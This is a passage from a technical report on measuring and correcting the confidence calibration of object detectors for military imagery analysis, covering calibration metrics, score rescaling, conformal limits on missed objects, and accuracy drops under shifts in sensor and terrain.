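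Testers also need to use the scores that the analyst will see. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that the class probabilities from Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, were too low in the raw network output but too high after post-processing. A calibration test on the raw output would therefore have shown underconfidence, even though the scores that reached the user were overconfident.

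### Whether the box fits

D-ECE treats a box that barely meets the IoU requirement and one that fits perfectly as equally correct. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, proposed a stricter measure, the localisation-aware expected calibration error (LaECE). Its target for the score is precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. For one class,

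LaECE = Σ (*n_b* / *N*) × |precision in bin *b* × mean IoU in bin *b* − mean score in bin *b*|

They used 25 bins and averaged the result over classes. In the top bin of the example, the mean score is 0.92 and precision is 0.70, a gap of 0.22. If the correct boxes in that bin have a mean IoU of 0.80, the target falls to 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56 and the gap grows to 0.36.

Averaging the error by class is useful for rare targets. If 9,900 detections labelled "car" have scores that are off by 0.01, and 100 labelled "launcher" have scores that are off by 0.40, the pooled error is about 0.014. The average of the two class errors is 0.205, from which the buyer can at least see that something is wrong.

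LaECE changes what a score means, though. A detector that scores this top bin at 0.56 is perfectly calibrated under LaECE, yet 70 per cent of those boxes are correct. Using 0.56 in the first rows of the launcher chain would understate the chance that the object is there. The same score could also come from boxes that are always correct but fit loosely. *On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) removes this ambiguity by dropping the IoU requirement. In its version, LaECE₀, the score should equal the expected IoU, with zero for a box that matches nothing.

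They criticise D-ECE because its scores don't show how well a box fits the object. This is a serious fault for an autonomous car, which must locate the edge of an obstacle. An analyst asking whether the box contains a launcher needs the probability that D-ECE tests, and can see whether the box fits. LaECE is more useful for measuring a runway from the box.

Improving a detector's calibration on one measure can worsen it on the other. Kuzucu and colleagues adjusted the scores of the detector D-DETR after training, using a formula fitted to minimise D-ECE. The D-ECE fell from 12.8 to 0.9 per cent, but the LaECE rose from 13.2 to 16.3 per cent, so a claim that a model "is calibrated" is incomplete without the name of the measure.

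### Surplus boxes flatter the average

A classifier tested on 1,000 images makes 1,000 predictions, but the number of detections depends on the confidence threshold. Most detectors produce many low-confidence boxes when the threshold is low. Oksuz and colleagues counted 86.4 detections per image from one detector on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with an average of 7.3 labelled objects per image.

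These weak boxes are often well calibrated, because boxes scored near zero are usually incorrect. Suppose the example detector also returned 9,000 boxes scored 0.01, of which 1 per cent were correct. The next table gives its D-ECE at four thresholds, assuming that the scores in each bin lie close to their mean.

| Threshold | Detections kept | D-ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.007 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.070 |
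| 0.5 | 400 | 0.145 |
| 0.9 | 150 | 0.220 |

The model is the same in every row. A supplier could truthfully report an error below 1 per cent for a system whose top scores are 22 points too high.

Oksuz and colleagues demonstrated the effect by padding a detector's output with dummy boxes one pixel in size, each with a random class and a score of zero. The dummies could not match any object, so their scores were perfectly calibrated. As the researchers added dummies, up to a total of 500 detections per image, the LaECE of a Faster R-CNN model fell from 15.1 to 0.9 per cent. AP didn't change, so neither measure reflected the worse output.

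Most studies that report D-ECE first discard boxes that score below a fixed threshold of 0.30. Kuzucu and colleagues found that this distorts comparisons, because detectors spread their scores differently between 0 and 1. Of five detectors they compared, RS R-CNN had the worst D-ECE at a threshold of 0.30 and the best at 0.70. They also object that the same studies calculate AP from the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image. The accuracy and calibration figures therefore describe two different sets of detections, neither of which is the set that a user with a threshold of, say, 0.6 would see.

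Their alternative is to choose a threshold for each model on separate validation images, using a measure that counts false alarms, misses and poor fit together:

LRP = (false alarms + misses + total fit error of correct boxes) / (false alarms + misses + correct boxes)

Unlike AP, this error rises when the output fills up with weak boxes, and it also rises when the threshold is so high that objects are missed. At its chosen thresholds, Co-DETR, one of the most accurate models in the study, found 77.3 per cent of the objects with a precision of 89.9 per cent, and its corrected scores differed from the actual IoU by 19.3 points on average. An analyst could use figures like these. However, the error measure counts a miss and a false alarm equally, which may be wrong for both a warning analyst and a targeting cell.

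### What tests of detectors have found

Accuracy is a poor guide to calibration. Kuzucu and colleagues tested 14 detectors on COCO, and before any correction their LaECE₀ ranged from 10.6 to 34.4 per cent. Models with nearly identical accuracy could be far apart:

| Detector | AP (%) | LaECE₀ before correction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GFL | 43.0 | 13.7 |
| UP-DETR | 42.9 | 34.4 |
| Co-DETR | 64.5 | 10.8 |
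| EVA | 64.5 | 17.4 |

A buyer choosing between EVA and Co-DETR on AP alone would see no difference. Even the best-calibrated of the 14 detectors gave confidence scores that were off by more than ten points on photographs similar to its training data.

Some published comparisons are unfair because of how the models were trained, not because of the metric. On Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, earlier work had trained D-DETR with settings designed for COCO, whose training set is about 40 times larger. Its D-ECE was 13.8 per cent, against 8.4 for a rival designed for good calibration. Kuzucu and colleagues then trained both models four times as long and on larger images. D-DETR's D-ECE fell to 2.9 per cent and the rival's to 4.0, which reversed their order. Much of D-DETR's original calibration error was therefore due to undertraining.

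The choice of images used to fit the correction also matters. The group fitted the same score correction to D-DETR twice, once on images from COCO and once on a different photo collection, and tested both versions on COCO. The version fitted on COCO had a D-ECE of 1.3 per cent. The other had 14.2 per cent, which is worse than the uncorrected model's 12.8 per cent. Both collections consist of ordinary photographs, and they surely differ less than images from two satellites' sensors do.

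Kuzucu and colleagues and Oksuz and colleagues worked with everyday photographs and street scenes, so none of these percentages is an estimate for satellite or radar imagery. A military buyer needs D-ECE measured on images from the sensor it will use, at the threshold it will use, with the highest-confidence bins reported separately.

### When the matching rule is wrong for the object

Every calibration figure depends on which boxes the testers count as correct. Suppose the testers in the three-bin example lowered the IoU requirement from 0.5 to 0.3 and the number of correct boxes in the top bin rose from 105 to 135. Precision in that bin would rise from 0.70 to 0.90, and confidence scores that had badly overestimated precision would match it almost exactly.

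For very small objects, the choice of what counts as a correct detection can dominate the result. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied detection of people in infrared images from drones flying at 60 to 130 metres. The average person fills 0.09 per cent of the image, and the smallest labelled boxes measure about 4 by 12 pixels. If a predicted box of that size is 2 pixels to the side of the label and 1 pixel too high, its IoU with the label is 0.30. The same offset gives an IoU of 0.87 for a box of 32 by 96 pixels.

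They propose to judge boxes by the normalised Wasserstein distance (NWD) instead. It treats each box as a blurred spot, densest at the centre, and measures how far one spot must move and stretch to become the other. Despite the name, a higher NWD means a closer match. For two boxes of equal size whose centres are *d* pixels apart,

NWD = e^(−*d* / *C*)

where *C* is a constant that Zhang and Su set to the typical object size in the training data, 15.6 pixels. The offset in the example gives an NWD of 0.87 whatever the size of the box.

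The two rules often give different results. Among detections with an IoU below 0.5 and no other labelled person who could confuse the match, 83.8 per cent had an NWD above 0.5. The median offset of these detections was 4.5 pixels, for people whose boxes measure about 22 pixels from corner to corner, so most of the detections were close to a real person. No detection had an IoU above 0.5 and an NWD below 0.5.

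Zhang and Su then tested the stricter rule, IoU, in training. They used a method meant to improve calibration, which pushes scores towards 1 for boxes that are correct by IoU and towards 0 for the rest. Compared with training without it, the method made LaECE worse, raising it from 0.069 to 0.076 where people stood out poorly from the warm background, from 0.065 to 0.073 where they stood out moderately and from 0.065 to 0.068 where they stood out well. It had been training the detector to give low scores to boxes that were on people. With NWD as the training target, the error measured by NWD was lower in all three groups, and mAP was practically the same (0.936 against 0.935).

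That improvement is partly circular, since NWD was used both for training and to measure the result. Zhang and Su also checked it using the plain distance between centres and report that the gain held up. The figure of 83.8 per cent needs more caution, because an NWD of 0.5 is a lenient threshold. With *C* at 15.6, it accepts a box of the correct size up to 10.8 pixels away, which can miss a person 4 pixels wide entirely. In a row of parked vehicles, the box might be on the next vehicle. A single value of *C* also suits only one typical object size, whereas a satellite scene can contain both cars and hangars.

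Their main argument still holds despite these objections. A calibration test that requires an IoU of 0.5 would rate the score of the slightly misplaced car box in the opening example as too high, which is wrong if the box only has to show an analyst where to look. If a weapon will use the coordinates, the tester should express the offset in metres on the ground.

### Missed objects and empty areas

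Calibration error does not account for missed objects, because a missed object has no box and so no score. The example detector made 398 correct detections. Its D-ECE is 0.07 whether the images contained 400 objects or 4,000, but its recall would be over 99 per cent in the first case and about 10 per cent in the second.

Negative judgements, such as "There are no launchers at the site", are common in intelligence work, but an ordinary detector attaches no probability to an area where it has drawn no boxes. An analyst might estimate one from the detector's recall, but recall is an average over a whole test set, so the estimate would be the same for a clear view of bare concrete and a cluttered, shadowed yard.

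Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, built a detector that does supply such a probability. They borrowed a tool from spatial statistics, the Poisson point process, which describes how points scatter over an area. For each pixel their network computes an intensity λ, the expected density of object centres at that spot. Adding up λ over an area *A* gives Λ(*A*), the number of objects expected there, and the probability that the area contains none is

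P(no objects in *A*) = e^(−Λ(*A*))

If the intensities over an airfield apron add up to 0.05, the probability that the apron is empty is 0.95. If they add up to 0.7, that probability is about 0.50. A user can choose any area as *A* after the model has run, which is useful when the question is about one compound rather than the whole image.

Training follows from the same formula. Apart from a constant, the penalty that the network learns to minimise is

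∫ λ(*x*) d*x* − Σ log λ(*x_i*)

where the integral covers the whole image and the *x_i* are the centres of the labelled objects. The sum rewards high intensity at the places where objects really are, and the integral penalises intensity everywhere else. Conventional training instead asks of many separate patches whether each contains an object, as though the answers were independent. Riedlinger and colleagues argue that this assumption fails in practice and that the resulting scores do not combine into a trustworthy probability for a larger area.

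If a model is well calibrated, 95 per cent of the areas to which it assigns a 0.95 probability of being empty will be empty. Riedlinger and colleagues tested this on street scenes, indoor robot footage and drone images. They report good calibration on image regions and detection performance comparable to that of standard models.

The approach has two limits for GEOINT. First, a Poisson process treats the counts in separate areas as independent once the intensities are fixed, but vehicles travel in convoys and park in rows. Finding one launcher should raise the probability of a second nearby, and the formula allows for this only if the network has already predicted a higher intensity there. Second, Riedlinger and colleagues note that their probabilities account for randomness in the data but not for uncertainty in the model itself, and they suggest adding another method to cover it. A high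 probability that an area is empty may therefore be unreliable on terrain unlike the training data.

Another weakness is that labels omit objects. DOTA's original labels left out more than half of the objects that annotators later marked, so a model trained on them would have learned to treat thousands of occupied patches as empty. A launcher inside a shed or under a net is normally unlabelled too, so even a well-calibrated score of 0.95 for "no launcher" is only the probability that none is visible.

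## Correcting scores and bounding errors

Developers can correct badly calibrated scores by rescaling them, retraining the detector or averaging several models, with each option taking more resources than the last. Conformal methods limit how many objects the system misses, which none of these corrections does. A system can also pass uncertain cases to a person.

### Rescaling the scores

Post-hoc calibration, the correction that requires the least work, applies a function to each score without changing the detector. The developer fits this function on labelled images not used in training.

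Temperature scaling is the simplest version. It divides the raw number *z* by a constant *T* before applying the sigmoid:

new score = σ(*z* / *T*)

A score of 0.92 comes from a *z* of 2.44. With *T* = 2, *z* becomes 1.22 and the score falls to about 0.77. Any *T* above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, so it raises those below 0.5, and 0.30 becomes 0.40. In the earlier three-bin example, a *T* of 2 would shrink the gap in the top bin from 22 points to seven. But 0.30 was already nearly the right score for the 600 boxes that received it, since 28 per cent of them were correct, and changing it to 0.40 would raise the overall D-ECE from 0.07 to 0.09.

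Platt scaling adds a second constant that can shift all the scores up or down. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) writes it as

new score = σ(*az* + *b*)

With *a* = 0.55 and *b* = −0.4, the scores of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.92 become 0.30, 0.46 and 0.72, and the D-ECE falls to about 0.02.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score should never mean a lower chance of being correct. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) defines it as the non-decreasing step function *f* that minimises

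Σ (*f*(*s_i*) − *y_i*)²

where *s_i* is the old score and *y_i* is 1 for a correct detection and 0 for a wrong one, as in the Brier score. Where the data break the assumption, the method merges neighbouring groups. If 50 boxes scored 0.80 are correct 60 per cent of the time and 50 boxes scored 0.85 only 50 per cent of the time, all 100 get a score of 0.55. This flexibility lets it fit almost any pattern of errors, including chance patterns in a small sample.

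The labelled images used for calibration must not come from the training set, because a model tends to be overconfident on images it has trained on. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) gives the example of a rain forecast model trained on data from before 2020 and calibrated on data from 2021 to 2025. The paper also proves that isotonic regression yields calibrated forecasts as the amount of data grows.

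These functions change only the scores, so they don't move boxes or find missed objects. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling (with a positive *a*) keep the detections of a class in the same order, so AP stays the same, while isotonic regression can create ties. The operating threshold has to change with the scores. A targeting cell that kept its threshold of 0.8 after a correction with *T* = 2 would no longer see the boxes that used to score 0.92.

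*Can We Trust You?* (2019), a study of detection for autonomous cars, notes that temperature scaling and isotonic regression optimise over a whole data set and do not guarantee a better score for each detection. If the score of a correct box drops from 0.92 to 0.77, it is further from the truth, even if the scores of the group as a whole now match its accuracy more closely.

### What rescaling achieves on detectors

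Kuzucu and colleagues adapted these methods to detectors by fitting a separate function for each class and leaving out boxes with very low confidence scores, which would otherwise dominate the fit. The table shows the LaECE₀ of one detector, D-DETR, in per cent.

| Correction | COCO | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 20.3 |
| Temperature scaling, one *T* for all classes | 12.5 | 20.9 |
| Temperature scaling by class, weak boxes left out | 10.6 | 12.7 |
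| Platt scaling, same treatment | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Isotonic regression, same treatment | 7.7 | 9.0 |

Standard temperature scaling was almost useless here, although most earlier studies used it as their benchmark for post-hoc methods. Isotonic regression reduced LaECE₀ to between 6.7 and 8.9 per cent across all 14 detectors. Even UP-DETR's error fell from 34.4 to 8.2 per cent.

Penquitt and colleagues likewise found that post-hoc calibration sharply reduced the calibration error of every detector on every data set they tried, and that isotonic regression beat Platt scaling. For ordinary classifiers, however, *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) found that Platt scaling on average improved log-loss, which penalizes confident errors heavily, while isotonic regression made it slightly worse. One likely reason is that isotonic regression can assign a score of exactly 0 or 1 when all the examples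 at one end of the scale have the same label, and a single exception then makes the log-loss infinite. For a class such as missile launchers, with perhaps 30 labelled examples, Platt scaling is probably the safer choice.

### Retraining for calibration

Training works by minimising a loss, a number that measures the model's errors on the training images. A calibration loss adds a penalty for scores that don't match results. In the form that Zhang and Su give,

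total loss = detection loss + λ × (1 / *N*) × Σ |*s_i* − *y_i*|

where λ sets the weight of the penalty.

If *y_i* can only be 1 or 0, this penalty favours overconfidence. For a kind of box that is correct 70 per cent of the time, a score of 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, whereas a score of 1 gives only 0.30. With squared differences, the average penalties would be 0.21 and 0.30, which favours the calibrated score of 0.7. The detection loss may counteract the overconfidence, so the outcome depends on λ and on the data.

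Results with training-time methods are mixed. A calibration loss based on IoU made the scores worse on Zhang and Su's infrared images. Focal loss, which gives less weight to easy examples, also made scores worse in one of the image-classification tests in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025).

Researchers disagree about whether retraining is worthwhile. *Beyond Classification* argues that it is, because training-time methods need no held-out images and have worked better when the test data differ from the training data. *Cal-DETR* (2023) presents one such method and reports lower D-ECE than both post-hoc correction and competing loss functions.

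Kuzucu and colleagues reply that these comparisons put the post-hoc methods at a disadvantage by fitting them on a different photo collection from the one used for testing. When fitted on matching images, Platt scaling and isotonic regression each reduced D-DETR's D-ECE on COCO from 12.8 per cent to about 1 per cent. Among five training-time methods, the lowest D-ECE was 8.7 per cent, from Cal-DETR, and the highest was 15.6 per cent, worse than with no correction.

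The claim about differing data also held up poorly in their tests. On artificially fogged street scenes, the LaECE₀ was 10.0 per cent with isotonic regression and 20.0 with Cal-DETR, against 18.5 for the uncorrected model. On a separate photo collection, both methods did slightly worse than no correction. Kuzucu and colleagues were promoting their own post-hoc versions, but tuning alone does not easily explain such a wide gap on matching data. An agency with a few hundred labelled images from the sensor in use should rescale the scores first and retrain the model only if that fails.

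Zhang and Su combined the two approaches. They used isotonic regression to further lower the calibration error of their retrained detector, but they warn that users must refit this correction whenever the sensor, altitude or kind of scene changes.

### Averaging models that learned from different experts

An ensemble runs several models on the same image and averages their scores. The models usually differ only in their random starting points or training settings. In *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging*, Campi, Tondo and colleagues (2026) instead trained each model on a different annotator's labels.

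Two experts of similar experience separately labelled the healthy organoids in the same 80 images. These organoids are small clumps of tissue grown from patients' tumours, and healthy ones look much like unhealthy ones. One expert marked about 60 per image and the other about 40. When the researchers matched the two sets of boxes at an IoU of 0.5, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.63, meaning the experts agreed on roughly 32 organoids per image.

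Campi and colleagues trained ten models on the first expert's labels and ten on the second's. The ensemble averages the scores of overlapping boxes, counting a model that draws no box there as zero. If all ten models trained on one expert's labels score an object at 0.9 and the other ten draw no box around it, its final score is 0.45. For comparison, they trained a second ensemble of 20 models on a random mixture of both experts' labels. On 20 further images that the experts had labelled together, the expert-specific ensemble had a D-ECE of 0.08 and the mixed one 0.15, with similar detection accuracy.

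Imagery analysts also disagree, for instance over whether a shape under a net is a launcher or a lorry. If an agency settles each dispute before training, the model is trained on a single definite label even where the analysts were split. Keeping each analyst's labels would let the score reflect that disagreement. However, the microscopy result is only an analogy, and it rests on two experts and a test set of 20 images. Campi and colleagues also did not compare their ensemble with a single rescaled model, which would have needed far less computation to run.

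An ensemble of 20 models needs about 20 times as much computing as one model, a serious burden for an agency that processes every incoming image. But larger ensembles were hardly better calibrated than small ones in this study, so an ensemble with one model per analyst might capture most of the benefit.

### From a better score to a limit on errors

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Suppose an agency wants the true class to be in the set 90 per cent of the time and has 500 held-out vehicles, each from a different image. For each vehicle, it computes 1 minus the model's score for the true class. It sorts these numbers from low to high and takes the 451st, because 0.9 × 501 rounds up to 451. If that number is 0.85, the set for a new vehicle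 includes every class scored at 0.15 or more. A vehicle scored 0.60 for lorry, 0.25 for launcher and 0.10 for bus gets the answer "lorry or launcher".

This covers the class of a box but not objects without a box. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the idea to any bounded error that can only shrink as the output becomes more cautious. The share of objects missed is such an error, since lowering the threshold never removes a box. The procedure has five steps:

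1. Set aside *n* labelled images that played no part in training, and choose a limit, for instance 10 per cent.
2. Run the detector on them and keep even the weakest boxes.
3. For each possible threshold, compute the share of objects missed in every image and average these shares. The result is the observed miss rate *R*.
4. Adjust *R* as if there were one more image in which the detector missed everything: adjusted rate = (*nR* + 1) / (*n* + 1).
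5. Choose the highest threshold at which the adjusted rate is within the limit.

With 500 images and a limit of 10 per cent, *R* can be at most (0.10 × 501 − 1) / 500, or 9.82 per cent. The following rates are invented.

| Threshold | Observed miss rate | Adjusted miss rate | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12.40% | 12.57% | no |
| 0.40 | 9.90% | 10.08% | no |
| 0.38 | 9.60% | 9.78% | yes |
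| 0.30 | 7.00% | 7.19% | yes |

Of these four thresholds, the system would use 0.38. The adjustment matters more when there are fewer images. With fifty images, the observed miss rate could be at most 8.2 per cent, and with nine it would have to be zero.

### What the limit covers

The expected miss rate on a new image is guaranteed to be at most 10 per cent if the new image and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they could have come in any order from the same source. The guarantee requires no assumption about how the detector works or whether its scores are calibrated.

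The limit, however, applies to an average over both the new images and the choice of held-out images. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on medical images of gut polyps, with a limit of 10 per cent on the share of polyp pixels missed. They split the images at random 1,000 times, each time using 1,000 for calibration and 781 for testing. The mean miss rate was 9.87 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so the rate must have exceeded 10 per cent in a large share of the splits, perhaps nearly half.

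The guarantee does not apply to individual images or rare classes. The detector may miss every object in a given image. If each image shows one object and launchers make up 2 per cent of the total, the detector can also miss every launcher and still stay within the limit. An agency can run the procedure on launchers alone, but with 30 images of one launcher each, the threshold would have to be low enough for the detector to miss no more than two of them. The guarantee also does not apply to a new theatre of operations, because its images do not come from the same source as the held-out ones.

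Empty images can make the average miss rate misleadingly low, particularly in overhead imagery. Suppose 450 of the 500 held-out images contain no object and the testers count each as having a miss rate of zero. The detector could then miss 98 per cent of the objects in each of the other 50 images and still meet the limit, with an average miss rate of 9.8 per cent. The testers should therefore hold out only images with at least one object, and the guarantee then applies only to such images.

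A targeting cell might prefer to limit the share of its detections that are wrong. The procedure cannot do this directly, because that share can rise or fall as the threshold drops. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for such errors the actual rate can exceed the limit by an arbitrary amount. A related method, Learn Then Test, can handle them, and researchers have used it to control precision and recall together in a medical setting, according to *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025).

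### Conformal methods on detectors and aerial images

Andéol and colleagues tune three settings on the same held-out images. They first choose a score threshold, then a margin to add around each box that passes it and a rule for which classes to list for that box. An output might be a slightly enlarged box labelled "boat or plane". The held-out images must resemble the images the system will process, but they need not resemble the training images. A command moving to a new theatre could therefore keep its old detector and recalibrate it on labelled local images, if it can get them in time.

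Only some guarantees for detectors count missed objects. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) distinguishes methods that calibrate the score threshold itself from methods that keep it fixed and enlarge the boxes until they cover the objects. Enlarging boxes fails when an image has none. In a study of railway signals with the threshold fixed at 0.3, the chosen limit was unattainable for two of three detectors. Only one of the detection studies the paper discusses, on lung nodules, reported how many false positives came with the guaranteed recall, which a buyer needs to know as well as the guarantee.

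*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) controls the miss rate of an alarm for the whole image, which closely matches how NGA uses detections to choose which images analysts open. There is less work on overhead imagery. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses conformal prediction to build sets of possible classes for aerial images when labelled data are scarce, and *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies it to boxes around runways seen from an aircraft. Neither paper covers searching a region for small vehicles, where false alarms would be most numerous.

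### Handing doubtful cases to a person

A system can also abstain, which means that it gives no answer on doubtful cases and refers them to an analyst. Coverage is the share of cases that the system keeps, and risk is the error rate among them. In the three-bin example, accepting only the top bin keeps 15 per cent of the detections:

| Detections accepted | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Top bin only | 15% | 30.0% |
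| Top two bins | 40% | 42.5% |
| All | 100% | 60.2% |

A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage at every cut-off. Like AP, it depends only on the order of the scores, so temperature scaling does not change it. Only a model that better separates right boxes from wrong ones can lower it. Calibration helps the user choose a point on the curve, because the user can estimate the risk at each cut-off from calibrated scores before anyone has labelled the new images. In Zhang and Su's study, the risk at 30 per cent coverage was 15.3 per cent with their calibration loss and 18.6 per cent with the IoU version, though this comparison is based on a single training run.

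Referring doubtful boxes to an analyst does not help find objects that the detector failed to box. *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers* (2024) proposes a reliability score for the whole image, based on the contrast in confidence between accepted and rejected predictions. An agency could send the lowest-scoring images to an analyst, whether or not they contain a box.

### The cost in speed

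Cautious thresholds and frequent referrals reduce the time that automation saves. If a system refers a share *r* of its cases to people, and each referred case takes as long as it did before automation, the whole process can speed up by at most a factor of 1/*r*. Referring a quarter of cases limits the gain to a factor of four. To keep a tenfold gain, like the one CSIS credits to the Maven Smart System, a command could refer at most one case in ten, even if the rest took no time.

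The loss is more acceptable in search. Suppose that guaranteeing 95 per cent recall in the earlier search for 100 launchers requires lowering the threshold until the model wrongly flags 2 per cent of other objects instead of 0.5 per cent. The model then returns about 4,100 boxes rather than 1,090. At ten seconds a box, checking them takes about 11 hours instead of three, but checking all 200,000 objects would take about 556 hours.

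Developers can recover part of the loss by training the model to account for the limit. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) did this for medical images and reduced the false positive rate by 23 to 42 per cent on average, while keeping the same guarantee on misses. Some detectors will still require so many referrals that they save no time. A commander who skips these checks to save time accepts the error rate that made them necessary.

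## How reliability changes with sensor, place, season and deception

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition model. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the model did well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the model was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but that its confidence indicated 90 per cent accuracy.

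If the first figure is precision and the second is the mean score, the D-ECE was at least 0.65 with any choice of bins, because it can't be smaller than the difference between the mean score and precision. But Simpson's account doesn't define either figure. The report names no model, sensor, sample size or threshold, and HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* calls the target a surface-to-air missile. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so outsiders can't tell which change lowered the accuracy. Simpson blamed the training data. His test shows that a model's scores can stay high while its accuracy falls sharply, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens.

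### Angle, place and snow

Images from different sensors often differ in their level of detail. A launcher 12 metres long and 3 metres wide covers 40 by 10 pixels at a resolution of 0.3 metres per pixel, but only 12 by 3 pixels at 1 metre. Software can enlarge the second image to match the first, but it can't restore the wheels or the missile tube. The viewing angle matters even at equal resolution. A model trained on side views of a launcher, which show its cab and raised tube, may not recognise it from above, where it can look like a plain rectangle.

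The best-documented failures in new places come from Maven. Its early training data were drone videos from the Middle East and other dry regions. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower when the team used the models in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of her book, gives the earlier success rate in Afghanistan as 70 per cent. Neither account defines the rate, and the test sets surely differed in more than their backgrounds.

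Snow caused a similar drop for tanks, from about 60 to 30 per cent, in the Bloomberg figures that Nordot relayed. Snow can change the ground around a vehicle and can also cover the vehicle itself. More training images of snowy fields may help with the changed background, but they cannot reveal a tank that is completely buried.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's models had to process images that combined snow, unfamiliar terrain and Russian armour. Manson said that detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent and recovered only after the team had collected new satellite images, including some of the tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and the suppliers had retrained the models. Some of the retraining was done overnight, she says in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), but gathering the images took longer. By May, Kraus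 writes, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to Ukraine. The models therefore recovered within about three months, but they were at their weakest in the opening weeks of the war.

Retraining did not eliminate false detections. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still produced ten per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, an area of 20 by 20 kilometres would yield 4,000. Outsiders have few ways to check such figures because the project, Kraus notes, has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years.

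New or altered equipment can cause errors even on familiar terrain. Manson said Maven's models could not distinguish intact tanks from those with their turrets blown off, which made them useless for assessing battle damage. A detector that marks a wreck as a tank, or leaves it unmarked, could mislead someone counting the tanks that can still fight.

### When only the base rate changes

Scores can also be wrong when launchers and other vehicles look the same as they did in testing but launchers are rarer. Suppose a model's scores are calibrated on a set in which half of the candidate objects are launchers. A score of 0.90 then means odds of nine to one. The odds before looking at the image were one to one, so the image multiplied them by nine. In a region where launchers make up 1 per cent of candidates, the odds start at one to 99. Multiplying by nine gives nine to 99, so the probability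 that the object is a launcher is about 0.08.

As a formula, with *s* the old score, *b*₁ the base rate at which it was calibrated and *b*₂ the new one,

new score = *s*(*b*₂/*b*₁) / [*s*(*b*₂/*b*₁) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*₂)/(1 − *b*₁)]

For the example, this is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.198), or 0.083. The table shows how quickly the probability that a high-scoring detection is correct drops as the base rate falls from the original 50 per cent.

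| Base rate in use | A score of 0.90 becomes | A score of 0.99 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The adjustment keeps boxes within a region in the same order, but it can reverse the order of boxes from different regions. A box scored 0.70 in an area where 20 per cent of candidates are launchers has an adjusted score of 0.37, compared with 0.08 for the box scored 0.90 in the other region. An analyst who ranks boxes from both regions by raw score will therefore check them in the wrong order. If a score has already been adjusted for a known missile base, raising it again because of the location counts the same evidence twice.

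The new base rate is usually unknown, but the user can estimate it from the share of candidates that the model flags, *q*. With *R* for recall and *F* for the share of other objects wrongly flagged,

*b*₂ = (*q* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*)

If the model flags 1.4 per cent of vehicles, and tests gave a recall of 90 per cent and an *F* of 0.5 per cent, the estimated base rate is about 1 per cent. If *F* has risen to 1 per cent in the new region, the true base rate is less than half that estimate. Both formulas assume that only the mix of objects has changed. They fail if the local lorries look more like launchers than the lorries in the test did. They also could not have corrected the scores in Simpson's test if the new angle had changed how the missiles looked.

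### Radar and the flattering test set

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds images from the echoes of microwave pulses that a moving aircraft or satellite sends out. It works at night and through cloud, so it is an obvious substitute when ordinary cameras can't image the ground. But a detector trained on photographs cannot be expected to work on SAR images, because they record how strongly surfaces return the microwave pulses.

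*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2025) surveys about 260 contributions and describes several reasons why models fail outside their training conditions. Radar echoes from the same patch of ground interfere with each other and cover the image with a grain called speckle. Tall objects appear to lean towards the sensor. A small change in viewing direction or steepness can change which parts of a vehicle produce the strongest echoes, so one tank may look like two different objects on two passes. Moving parts, added equipment, camouflage and partial cover also change the echoes.

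The field's best-known test, MSTAR, barely reveals these problems. It is a US collection of 14,557 radar images of ten vehicle types, taken from aircraft in the 1990s. Accuracy under its standard protocol has risen from 90 per cent in 2001 to 99.95 per cent in 2025, or one error in 2,000 images. Zhou and colleagues think such figures often reflect tuning to the data set more than practical performance. Models trained under the standard conditions often do worse when testers change the viewing angle, the vehicle's configuration or the sensor.

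A small staged collection makes recognition easier. MSTAR's images are small crops, so the model only has to name a vehicle that someone has already found. Every vehicle also belongs to one of the ten types. Staging can also create accidental clues. If each vehicle stood on its own patch of ground during the flights, a model could score well by recognising the ground.

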